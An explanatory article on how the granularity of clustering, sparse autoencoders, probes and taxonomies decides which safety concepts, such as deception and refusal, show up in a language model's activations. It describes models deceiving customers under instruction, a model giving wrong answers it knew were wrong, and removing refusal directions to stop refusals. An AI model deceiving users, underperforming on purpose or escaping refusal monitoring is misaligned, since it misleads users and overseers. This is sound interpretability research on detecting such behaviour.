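# How the granularity of a decomposition decides which safety-relevant concepts are visible in a language model

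## Four ways to divide up a model's activations, and what sets how fine each one is

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Much of this work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, aims to make them safer. A model can write a reassuring reply while its activations, the numbers it computes internally, indicate that the reply is false. A developer who could read those activations would not have to rely on the text alone. Researchers therefore search models for concepts such as deception, refusal and harmful intent.

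A *concept* is a property that people name. A *feature* is a property that the model is supposed to represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the units of a network's representations that can't be broken down into simpler independent ones. A feature may or may not match a concept, and it is an open question whether features exist apart from the methods that find them. Those methods divide the model's activations into parts. Each has a setting that controls how fine the parts are, and this *granularity* affects which concepts turn up. The four methods that matter most here are clustering, sparse autoencoders, probes and human taxonomies.

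### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. This list has between 2,048 and 5,120 entries in several of the Qwen models for which *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides interpretability tools.

An activation with 2,048 entries is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A *direction* is a line in that space. To measure how far an activation lies along it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products (the dot product). The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that models store features in this way, as directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as

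f(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) aᵢ

where x is a text, f(x) is the activation, zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in that text, and aᵢ is the direction that represents the feature. A question about dogs would then produce the "question" direction plus the "dog" direction, each scaled by its strength.

Reading a feature back out is a separate step. It takes a reading direction pᵢ, and the dot product of pᵢ with the activation gives

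zᵢ(x)(pᵢ·aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(x)(pᵢ·aⱼ)

The first term is the one we want, provided pᵢ·aᵢ is close to 1. The second is interference from every other feature present in the text. Interference would vanish if all the directions were perpendicular, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. A model that can write about tax law, knitting and enzymes presumably needs far more than d concepts.

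According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a model can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, as long as few features are present at once. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in two dimensions, arranged as a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, reading one of them gives 1.31, which is a tolerable error. Two features that are not neighbours interfere more, and the reading drops to 0.19. With all five present, the directions cancel and the activation is zero. Interference is much less of a problem in a space of thousands of dimensions, where directions chosen at random are almost perpendicular. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m features are present at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store all of them and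 read each with a dot product. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also proved a nearly matching lower limit, so linear reading cannot do much better. Non-linear reading needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

These proofs show what a model could do, but evidence that a trained model does it is harder to get. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that a concept can lie along a direction without the model holding more features than dimensions. Still, single entries of an activation often respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars in Bereska and Gavves's example, and this is the practical reason for dividing activations in some other way.

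### Four methods on one set of replies

Suppose a model answers customers' questions about a used laptop, and its instructions state that the battery is faulty. A researcher collects 200 replies. The model mentions the fault in 100, denies it in 60, and praises the screen without mentioning the battery in 40. The researcher takes the activations at one layer and averages them over each reply, which gives one point per reply.

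*K-means clustering* sorts the points into k groups, or *clusters*, with k fixed in advance and each point in exactly one cluster. The usual algorithm places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. It tries to minimise the total squared distance between points and their centres, which is how *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) defines k-means. The algorithm uses no labels, so it isn't guided to separate honest replies from dishonest ones. With k = 2, the laptop replies might divide into long and short ones. With k = 3, the clusters might happen to match the three kinds of reply, and with k = 20, the denials might be spread across several clusters.

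The number of clusters varies widely between studies. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used 400 for one of its baselines, which used a hierarchical clustering method related to k-means. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) cites earlier work that found 1,000 in BERT, an older language model. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) replaces clustering with a learned codebook, but the number of entries, K, is still a setting.

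A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) lets one activation belong to several parts at once. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list s that consists mostly of zeros, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list:

s = φ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Ds + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and φ sets low values to zero. Each position in s is a *latent*. It has its own direction, which is one column of D, and it fires on an activation when its value is above zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use the word "latent" precisely to keep these learned units apart from the features that the model may have. Training minimises

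‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(s)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the number or size of the active latents, and λ sets its weight. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a higher λ increases sparsity but worsens the reconstruction. One common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values.

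An SAE's *dictionary size*, or width, is its number of latents, and its *L0* is the average number of latents that fire on one activation. A larger dictionary has room for narrower latents, and *Qwen-Scope* includes wider SAEs for some models for this purpose. Widening the dictionary can be awkward, because a broad latent may split into narrower ones (feature splitting) or stop firing on cases that a narrower latent now covers (feature absorption).

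The training text is a third setting. A set of 200 laptop replies is too small to train an SAE on, so a researcher studying them runs them through a finished dictionary, whose latents reflect whatever was common in the text someone else trained it on. McDougall and colleagues, at Google, trained their SAEs on text similar to what the Gemma 3 models had learned from, then tuned copies on chat conversations for the chat versions of the models.

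Clustering and SAEs are closely related. Budd and colleagues show that k-means amounts to an autoencoder in which exactly one unit switches on, always at the same strength. An SAE allows several units to switch on at once, at varying strengths. A TopK SAE with 50 latents, of which three fire at a time, divides the space into as many as 19,600 regions, one for each possible trio, while k-means with 50 clusters divides it into 50. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) relied on this similarity in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They wanted a short list of the kinds of step in a model's written reasoning, so they trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents on activations averaged over sentences. Scores for the resulting categories rose with dictionary size but levelled off at around 10 to 20 latents, and the dictionaries they chose had 5 to 15. When they retrained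 one 15-latent SAE from five random starting points, 93% of the latents matched from run to run, compared with roughly 30% in earlier work on large SAEs.

That stability is reassuring, but it does not prove that the model reasons in 15 kinds of step. Dorrell (2026) warns in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the output of an SAE reflects both the network under study and the assumptions built into the SAE.

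A *probe* instead starts with a concept the researcher has already chosen. The researcher labels the 200 activations "deceptive" or "honest" and fits a simple classifier to them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes the two standard methods. Logistic regression converts the score w·h + b into a probability between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the direction w and the offset b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Difference of means needs no such training and simply subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. The refusal direction, which researchers use to study how models turn down requests, comes from the second method.

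Studies in this field often measure a detector's success by recall and AUC. *Recall* is the share of true cases on which a detector fires, so a probe that flags 80 of the 100 deceptive laptop replies has a recall of 0.8. *AUC* is the chance that a detector scores a random true case above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recall, unlike AUC, depends on the alarm threshold, so two detectors with similar AUCs can have very different recalls. In one test by Moustafa and colleagues, a Mistral model gave wrong answers to questions on hazardous topics although it had earlier shown the right ones. The logistic probe and the difference-of-means probe had nearly equal AUCs, 0.64 and 0.62, but their recalls were 0.96 and 0.00.

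A probe's granularity depends on its labels, since it has no dictionary size. A researcher can label all 100 bad replies "deceptive", or divide them into "denial" and "omission". Labels can also come from the instructions given to the model. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive, and trained a probe to tell from the activations which instruction was in force. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not just detect whether the statement was true. Across 2,000 such probes, the wording of the instruction pair, which defines what "deceptive" means, accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the choice of layer accounted for 2.7%.

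A *taxonomy* is a list of categories written by people. To apply it to activations, people or another model first assign each example to a category, and then a researcher averages the activations in each category or trains a probe for it. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, sorts those requests into 44 categories under 4 broad domains, partly because older tests had grouped very different requests together as "illegal activities". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a safety filter, has 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. The level of detail changes the findings even when researchers only measure a model's responses. In *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), models refused hate speech more consistently than any other category, but refusal rates varied considerably across the finer categories within it.

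### The settings and who chooses them

| Method | What sets the granularity | Values in use | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Number of clusters | 400 in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*; 1,000 in earlier work on BERT | The analyst, before the run or after comparing several values |
| SAE | Dictionary size | 5 to 50 latents for Venhoff and colleagues; about 16,000 to 1 million for McDougall and colleagues | Whoever trains the SAE; later users pick from the sizes on offer |
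| SAE | Sparsity (L0) | 50 or 100 in *Qwen-Scope*; targets from 10 to 150 for McDougall and colleagues | Whoever trains the SAE |
| SAE | Training text | General text, or chat conversations | Whoever trains the SAE |
| Probe | Labels | One label for all deception, or one for each of the 16 types that Natarajan and colleagues took from an older human taxonomy | Whoever labels the examples or writes the instructions that stand in for labels |
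| Taxonomy | Number and depth of categories | 44 in *SORRY-Bench*; 2,940 subcategories in *HaloGuard 1.0* | The authors of the list, who may follow laws and company policies |

Someone has to choose each of these values. Data can inform the choice, as when Venhoff and colleagues looked for the levelling-off, but they first had to decide what makes a good set of categories. They chose consistency, completeness and little overlap.

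### Three senses of "visible"

Researchers who mean different things by "visible" can look at the same laptop replies and disagree about whether a concept is visible in a decomposition.

In the narrowest sense, a concept is visible when it has a unit of its own. Suppose a small dictionary has a unit for deception, a latent that fires on 92 of the 100 deceptive replies and on 4 of the honest ones. Suppose a larger dictionary instead has one latent that fires on 56 of the 60 denials and another that fires on 35 of the 40 omissions. As detectors of deception, these two latents have recalls of only 0.56 and 0.35, so neither counts as a unit for deception. In the larger dictionary, denial has gained a unit but deception no longer has one, even though the model and its replies are the same.

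A concept can also be visible in a second sense, if it can be read from a combination of units. In the larger dictionary, the rule "either latent fires" catches 91 of the 100 deceptive replies, about as many as the single latent did. A probe generalises this rule by taking a weighted sum of the latents, or of the entries of the raw activation. Its success shows visibility only in this second sense. The probe finds its direction using labels that someone supplied, so its success doesn't show that clustering or an SAE would have separated deception without them.

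A unit is visible in the third sense if changing it changes what the model does. The usual test is *steering*, which means adding a direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model is writing. Suppose a researcher subtracts the denial latent's direction and has the model write new replies in place of the 60 denials. If 45 of the new replies mention the faulty battery, the latent is visible in this sense. If all 60 still deny the fault, the latent detected the denials but did not help produce them.

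Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored latents from two Gemma 2 models on how well each matched the words that activated it and how strongly it promoted related words in the output. Latents rarely scored high on both. One latent in an early layer activated reliably on the word "primary", but turning it up enough to have any effect made the model write "school" over and over. Another, in a later layer, scored zero on the first measure, and turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Keeping only latents with high output scores roughly doubled the number of concept-related words in the steered text.

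The second and third senses can also differ. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) informally reports that some latents with a large effect on a probe's reading had no similar effect on the text the model wrote. This is mathematically possible because, as Garg and colleagues show, the direction that reads a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that represents it, at least when the lengths of the two are unrestricted. Adding a good probe's direction to an activation therefore may not add the concept.

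Standard SAE training does not optimise for the third sense either, because it rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and neither guarantees an effect on behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues therefore used their SAE only to name and detect kinds of reasoning step, and trained separate directions to produce those steps. McDougall and colleagues instead trained a few of their SAEs for a short extra round that also penalised changes in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

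## Concepts too rare for the dictionary to include

An SAE can lack a latent for a concept because the concept is rare. Training minimises the average loss over a huge number of tokens, and a latent lowers that average only on the tokens where it fires. Its value is therefore roughly how often it fires times how much it lowers the loss each time. Suppose one latent would fire on one token in 1,000 and lower the loss there by 1 unit, while another would fire on one token in 10 million and lower the loss there by 50. The common latent would lower the average loss by 0.001 and the rare one by 0.000005, which is 200 times less. When latents are scarce, training will tend to produce the common one.

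Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) point out in *Decoding Dark Matter* that leaving out rare concepts is a problem for safety work, because those concepts may be the dangerous ones. SAEs can also miss rare concepts outside language. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), the SAE did not learn a latent for purple underparts because so few of the bird images showed them.

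### How common a concept has to be

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic estimated how often a concept must occur for a dictionary to include it. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's chatbot models at the time.

The larger dictionaries covered more concepts. The 4-million and 34-million SAEs had a group of earthquake latents close to their latents for places around San Francisco, but the 1-million SAE had nothing similar near its San Francisco latent. This is a different effect from the splitting of the broad "San Francisco" latent into narrower ones. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet even in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60%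 of the boroughs.

Researchers checked for a latent by giving the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described what each latent fired on, and a person judged whether any description was specific to Feynman. "Mid-20th century physicists" did not count. The test would have missed a borough's latent that ranked sixth, so the 60% figure for boroughs could be somewhat too low.

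To compare coverage with frequency, the team then took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text like the SAEs' training text. Common names nearly always had a latent and rare ones mostly did not. In each SAE, the frequency at which a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which are those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Many latents in the larger SAEs were dead.

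| Latents in the SAE | Share dead | Live latents | Even chance of a latent at slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

The total size of a dictionary can overstate how fine-grained it is. From the smallest SAE to the largest, the number of latents grew 32-fold, but the number of live latents grew only about 11-fold. The count of dead latents is also rough at this scale, because a latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of not firing in 10 million tokens and so appearing dead.

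Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule follows from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item occurs about 1/n as often as the most common one. If a dictionary with N live latents covered the N most common concepts, the rarest concept in it would have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

### A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens

Suppose a narrow safety concept, such as a chatbot denying a product fault because it was instructed to, occurs once in a billion tokens of training text. In the largest of the three SAEs, a concept had to occur about 83 times in a billion tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent. By the same rule, the safety concept would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, or 2.9 billion in total if 65% were again dead.

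The SAE would also need more training text. If it needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, say 1,000, this one would take a trillion tokens. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, used an SAE with 2.1 million latents trained on 136 billion tokens, in which such a concept would occur about 136 times. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training the model had.

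These figures are only as reliable as the rule behind them, which comes from single-word names, and deception can't be counted by searching for a word. Broad concepts related to deception are also common in ordinary text, and Templeton and colleagues found latents for secrecy, for biding one's time and for what they labelled "treacherous turns". The texts that most strongly activated the "treacherous turns" latent included complaints about companies that turn on their users once they dominate a market. Web text contains many examples of betrayal but far fewer of a chatbot misleading the person it is talking to, so a dictionary is more likely to lack the narrower concept.

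### Two dictionaries for one refusal direction

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text much like Claude's own training text, so a concept that was rare for the SAE was also rare for the model. When an SAE lacked a feature for a concept, they could not tell whether the SAE's training text had too few examples or the model had never formed a clear feature for it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) separated the two possibilities in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* by keeping the model fixed and changing only the SAE's training text.

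The model was Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot model with 24 layers. The researchers trained two SAEs on activations from the middle of the model, each with 32,768 latents and each on 400 million tokens of text. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text and documents, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million chatbot conversations. Both datasets included the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, so the Pile SAE had at least been trained on the format of a chat.

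They computed the refusal direction at the last token of 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Then they passed the same activations through each SAE and recomputed the direction from the reconstructions. The direction from the chat SAE's reconstructions was much closer to the original.

They also tested how many latents each SAE needed to approximate the refusal direction. They ranked the latents by how much their average strength differed between harmful and harmless instructions, kept the top k, and fitted the weighted sum of those k directions that came closest to the refusal direction. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

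The latents' firing patterns explain the gap. The top chat latent fired on the markers at the end of a harmful request, just before the model refuses. The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction fired on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they appeared. Kissane and colleagues read it as a coarser latent for "referring to harm". They removed each latent's direction from the model's activations, at every token and layer, and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction prevented more refusals than removing the web-text latent's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. So the chat dictionary had a separate latent for refusal that affected the model's behaviour.

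This gap would have been hard to detect from general quality scores. On chat text, the chat SAE reproduced 81% of the variation in the activations, compared with 75% for the web-text SAE. A developer could easily accept a loss of six percentage points without suspecting that the web-text SAE had no clean latent for refusal.

These results call for caution because Qwen1.5 0.5B is a tiny model, the SAEs used an older design, and the researchers trained only one SAE on each dataset. The last point matters because individual latents depend partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. A second web-text SAE might therefore have had a better refusal latent by luck.

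Two findings make luck a less likely explanation. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs of the older design, which Kissane and colleagues used, were more stable than newer TopK ones. Kissane and colleagues also trained another pair of SAEs on the version of the model without chat training, the base model. The base-model SAE trained on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, although the direction came from the chat model. The choice of text therefore mattered more than the model version.

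An SAE trained on web text can be fine-grained enough to capture safety-relevant concepts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used an SAE trained on pretraining documents, applied it to chats, and found latents that influence whether a model misbehaves. That SAE had 64 times as many latents as the ones in the refusal study. Kissane and colleagues suspected that a wider dictionary might solve their problem too, but they did not test it.

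### Training text as a resolution setting

In the refusal study, changing the training text replaced a broad latent for harm with a narrow one for harmful requests, while the dictionary size stayed the same. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. If the frequency rule holds for small SAEs, a dictionary of 32,768 live latents covers concepts that occur at least once in about 33,000 tokens. Suppose an average chat has 400 tokens and one chat in 50 contains a harmful request. The end of a harmful request then occurs once in 20,000 tokens, which is often enough for a latent. If web text has one such request in a million tokens, the request is far too rare for a latent, but mentions of bombs and terrorists may still be common enough.

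Changing the text an SAE is trained on mostly moves detail from one subject to another, whereas a larger dictionary can add detail everywhere. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured this tradeoff in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. Their SAE for a Qwen model, trained on educational web pages, reproduced 72% of the variation on general text and about 69% on United Nations debates. Further training on the debates alone raised the score on debates to 85% but cut the score on general text to 52%. They got a better balance by leaving the original SAE unchanged and training a small second SAE, with 1,024 latents, on the first one's errors on the debates. Together the two SAEs reached 77% on the debates and stayed at 72% on general text. These scores measure only reconstruction, so we can't tell from them which concepts gained or lost a latent.

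Anthropic tried a milder change, called oversampling, on the subject of biological weapons. Its 34-million-latent SAE had few latents specific to the subject, and the most relevant ones concerned materials for dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and drugs. According to *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training mix. The latent that best predicted harmful requests on the subject then fired on text about modifying pathogens. Oversampling can require little extra text. By the frequency rule, 82 more examples per billion tokens would bring a concept that appears once per billion tokens up to the threshold of the 34-million-latent SAE.

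Adding text to an SAE's training data also has less obvious limits. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues) compares detectors of harmful biology requests built on the latents of SAEs trained with and without the extra text. The extra text improved detection on every test set except the one written by humans. Both the extra text and the detectors' training examples were synthetic, so some of the gain may reflect the style of synthetic requests.

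Someone who oversamples a concept must know in advance what to look for and have examples of it. Muhamed and colleagues reduce the number of examples needed by using a small set to find more. In one experiment, they took 9,200 tokens of physics papers, searched a large web collection for similar passages, and continued training a general SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they found. The resulting latents covered more of the rare physics words than latents from further training on the whole collection.

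They also changed the loss so that rare cases count for more. In place of the average of the losses L₁ … L_N on a batch of examples, they minimised

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(t Lᵢ)]

This is close to the ordinary average when t is near zero and approaches the worst loss in the batch as t grows. With two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, the average is 2, but t = 5 gives 2.86. A large t therefore gives badly reconstructed examples, which are often rare ones, much more influence on what the SAE learns. Muhamed and colleagues report that the SAE covers more rare concepts, but its latents offer less precise control over each.

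### Gemma Scope 2 and Safe-SAIL

Developers have since trained public SAEs on chat text. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, includes a chat version of every base-model SAE. McDougall and colleagues started from each base-model SAE and tuned it on the chat model's replies to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another public collection, so researchers can compare the two versions directly. The release page lists refusal mechanisms and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) among the intended uses.

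*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262,000 latents, eight times as many as in the refusal study, and an L0 between 30 and 60 for studying a behavioural trait. It is unclear whether such SAEs are enough to capture a given safety concept. McDougall and colleagues ran most of their evaluations on pretraining text, and they list as an open problem how much an SAE misses that a wider one would capture. The team had already lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research after disappointing results on tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

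The concepts an SAE learns can depend on the unit of text it is trained on, as well as the text's subject. In June 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread trained two SAEs on the same chat collection, one on activations from single tokens and one on activations averaged over a whole turn. On a turn about a number puzzle, the token-level SAE's strongest latents were for digits and arithmetic. The turn-level SAE's strongest latent was for incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is a property of the whole turn and not of any single token.

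With so many settings on offer, a researcher needs some way to choose an SAE before paying to interpret thousands of latents. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Safe-SAIL*. They took requests about pornography, politics, violence and terror, and had a language model rewrite each one without the sensitive concept but otherwise as similar as possible. For each latent k, they computed the share of the n pairs in which it fired on the original and stayed silent on the rewrite:

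freq_k = (1/n) Σᵢ Cᵢ(1 − Dᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is 1 if the latent fires on the original request in pair i and 0 otherwise, and Dᵢ is the same for the rewrite. The SAE's score is the number of latents for which this share exceeds 0.25. To test the score, Weng and colleagues trained SAEs with about 20,000 latents each on one component of a Qwen2.5 model's middle layer, varying how many latents could fire at once. They then carried out the resource-intensive interpretation that the score is meant to avoid.

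| Latents active at once | Reconstruction error | Quick score | Safety latents after interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

Unlike reconstruction error, the quick score ranked the five SAEs in the right order. The SAE with the best reconstruction had no safety latents. Weng and colleagues attribute the decline beyond 200 active latents to the small share of the model's activity that safety topics take up. In their account, as more latents fire together, their directions spread out and fewer fall in that small region. The last row may have a simpler cause, which is that the activations have 2,048 entries, so 2,000 active latents can rebuild almost anything without matching a concept.

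The score was less reliable across different parts of the model. An SAE trained on another component scored 120, below the 130 in the first row, yet yielded 505 safety latents. The SAEs were trained only on requests and replies about the four sensitive topics, so the counts are weak evidence about dictionaries trained on general text. Those topics do not include deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals.

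### A missing latent and missing information

None of these gaps shows that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, including those without a latent. Qwen1.5's refusal direction was the same whichever SAE the researchers used, and researchers could find it from 64 pairs of instructions without an SAE.

A combination of latents can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify with one latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state. The web-text SAE likewise captured part of the refusal direction, but spread it over dozens of latents, so a researcher inspecting them one at a time could miss it.

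Information can also remain in the SAE's error, the part of each activation that the reconstruction leaves out. Bricken and colleagues trained a detector of harmful biology requests on the error alone, and it did about as well as detectors trained on the latents or on the full activations. They did not investigate why, but they suggest that the sparsity penalty makes latents fire too weakly, which would leave a trace of every active latent in the error. If so, the error contains traces of concepts the dictionary does have, and the detector's success is not evidence that the dictionary missed any.

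## How dictionary size and sparsity split and merge concepts

A concept that is common enough to get a latent can still lose it in a larger dictionary, or in one of the same size with a different sparsity. The training loss doesn't reward latents for matching concepts, so training tends to move towards a different arrangement of latents if that lowers the loss. Researchers have described four distortions that result.

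| Distortion | What happens to the latents | How the concepts relate | Part of the loss that favours it | Where it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | Several narrow latents replace a broad one, and no latent covers the broad concept | The broad concept includes the narrow ones | Reconstruction and sparsity together | Larger dictionaries |
| Feature absorption | The broad latent remains but does not fire on cases that a narrow latent covers | The broad concept includes the narrow one | Sparsity | Larger dictionaries, lower L0 |
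| Feature hedging | A latent for one concept takes in part of another concept that has no latent | Any correlation, positive or negative | Reconstruction | Smaller dictionaries |
| Composition | Each latent stands for a combination of concepts | None needed | Sparsity | Larger dictionaries |

### Splitting

In an example from 2023 that Leask and colleagues recount, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing any file as plain text using mostly letters and digits. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and passages that encode ASCII characters. Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. The "San Francisco" latent in their 1-million-latent SAE became two latents in the 4-million-latent SAE and eleven in the 34-million-latent one. The new latents had directions close to the original's and represented more specific concepts.

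Narrow latents improve the reconstruction because they capture details that a broad latent leaves out, but the broad concept can lose its own latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. The model's behaviour may depend on the general category, but no latent represents it any more.

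Splitting does little harm if the pieces are easy to find. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) searched public SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model for latents that detect a word's first letter. One SAE with about 16,000 latents had two for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. To find splits automatically, they trained a probe on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

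The two L latents together represent what a single latent could, and which is more useful depends on the task. Deception is harder to study than letters, which come in only two cases, because nobody has a complete list of the kinds of deception.

### Why one active latent costs less than two

The usual sparsity penalty, L1, adds up the strengths of the active latents. Training could lower this penalty without activating fewer latents, by making the strengths tiny and the directions long, so Templeton and colleagues multiplied each strength by the length of its direction. Dorrell shows that this modified penalty has the same solutions, apart from scaling, as L1 with every direction fixed at length 1. The examples below use directions of length 1.

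Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions, and both are present at strength 1. The activation is their sum, which has length √2, or about 1.41. Two latents, one for each concept, reconstruct it with an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" latent that points along the sum reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of about 1.41. If the penalty counts active latents instead of adding their strengths, the single latent reduces it from 2 to 1.

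In composition, a larger SAE uses one latent for a combination of concepts that a smaller SAE represents separately. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two of them fire on every coloured shape. A larger SAE has nine, one for each combination, and only one fires. Small dictionaries have less room for composition because it needs spare latents, and the number grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations but only 20 separate concepts.

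A large dictionary can combine concepts into a single latent even when they are unrelated, like colour and shape. For example, a model might represent lying separately from the subject of the lie, while the dictionary has latents for lying about medicine, lying about money and lying about the model itself. A researcher who finds no general latent for lying might wrongly conclude that the model has no general representation of it. Leask and colleagues found signs of this kind of composition in real SAEs, both by swapping latents between dictionaries of different sizes (stitching) and by training a second SAE (a meta-SAE) on the first one's directions.

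The same saving can lead an SAE to split a feature that has no separate parts. Some features may lie along a curve instead of a line. For example, GPT-2's activations for the names of weekdays form a loop. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs trained on points on a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent fired on one arc, and together the arcs covered the circle. Adding latents slightly reduced the total loss.

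Adding latents lowers the sparsity penalty, measured here as the sum of the activations. If the latents' directions are evenly spaced around a unit circle and must rebuild every point exactly, the penalty for a point halfway between two neighbouring directions is 1.41 with 4 latents, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. The circle has no natural borders, so the number of arcs it is divided into depends entirely on the dictionary.

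### A worked example of absorption

Absorption applies the same arithmetic to a concept and a special case of it. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

Suppose a model represents deception along a unit vector d, and lying about its identity, such as claiming to be human, along a perpendicular unit vector i. Every lie about identity is also a deception, so i is active only when d is. The activation is d + i for a lie about identity and d for other deceptive replies.

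With one latent for d and one for i, both fire on a lie about identity, and the sparsity penalty is 2. Now suppose the second latent points along d + i instead. It can reconstruct the activation alone, with a penalty of 1.41, as long as the "deception" latent stays off. The "deception" latent does stay off if its encoder direction is d − i. The dot product of d − i with d is 1, so the latent still fires on other deceptions, but the dot product with d + i is 0, so it doesn't fire on lies about identity. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the second, even though its "deception" latent misses lies about identity.

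*A is for Absorption* contains a general version of this argument. It uses a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The broad latent reads d − δi, and the narrow latent writes i + δd. On a lie about identity, the broad latent then fires at strength 1 − δ and the narrow one at strength 1, and the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The proof leaves the length of the directions free, so the L1 cost is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1. If the penalty takes length into account, as in Templeton and colleagues' loss, the cost is

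(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This equals 2 at δ = 0, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Both penalties keep falling as δ rises, so neither would make training stop at an intermediate value.

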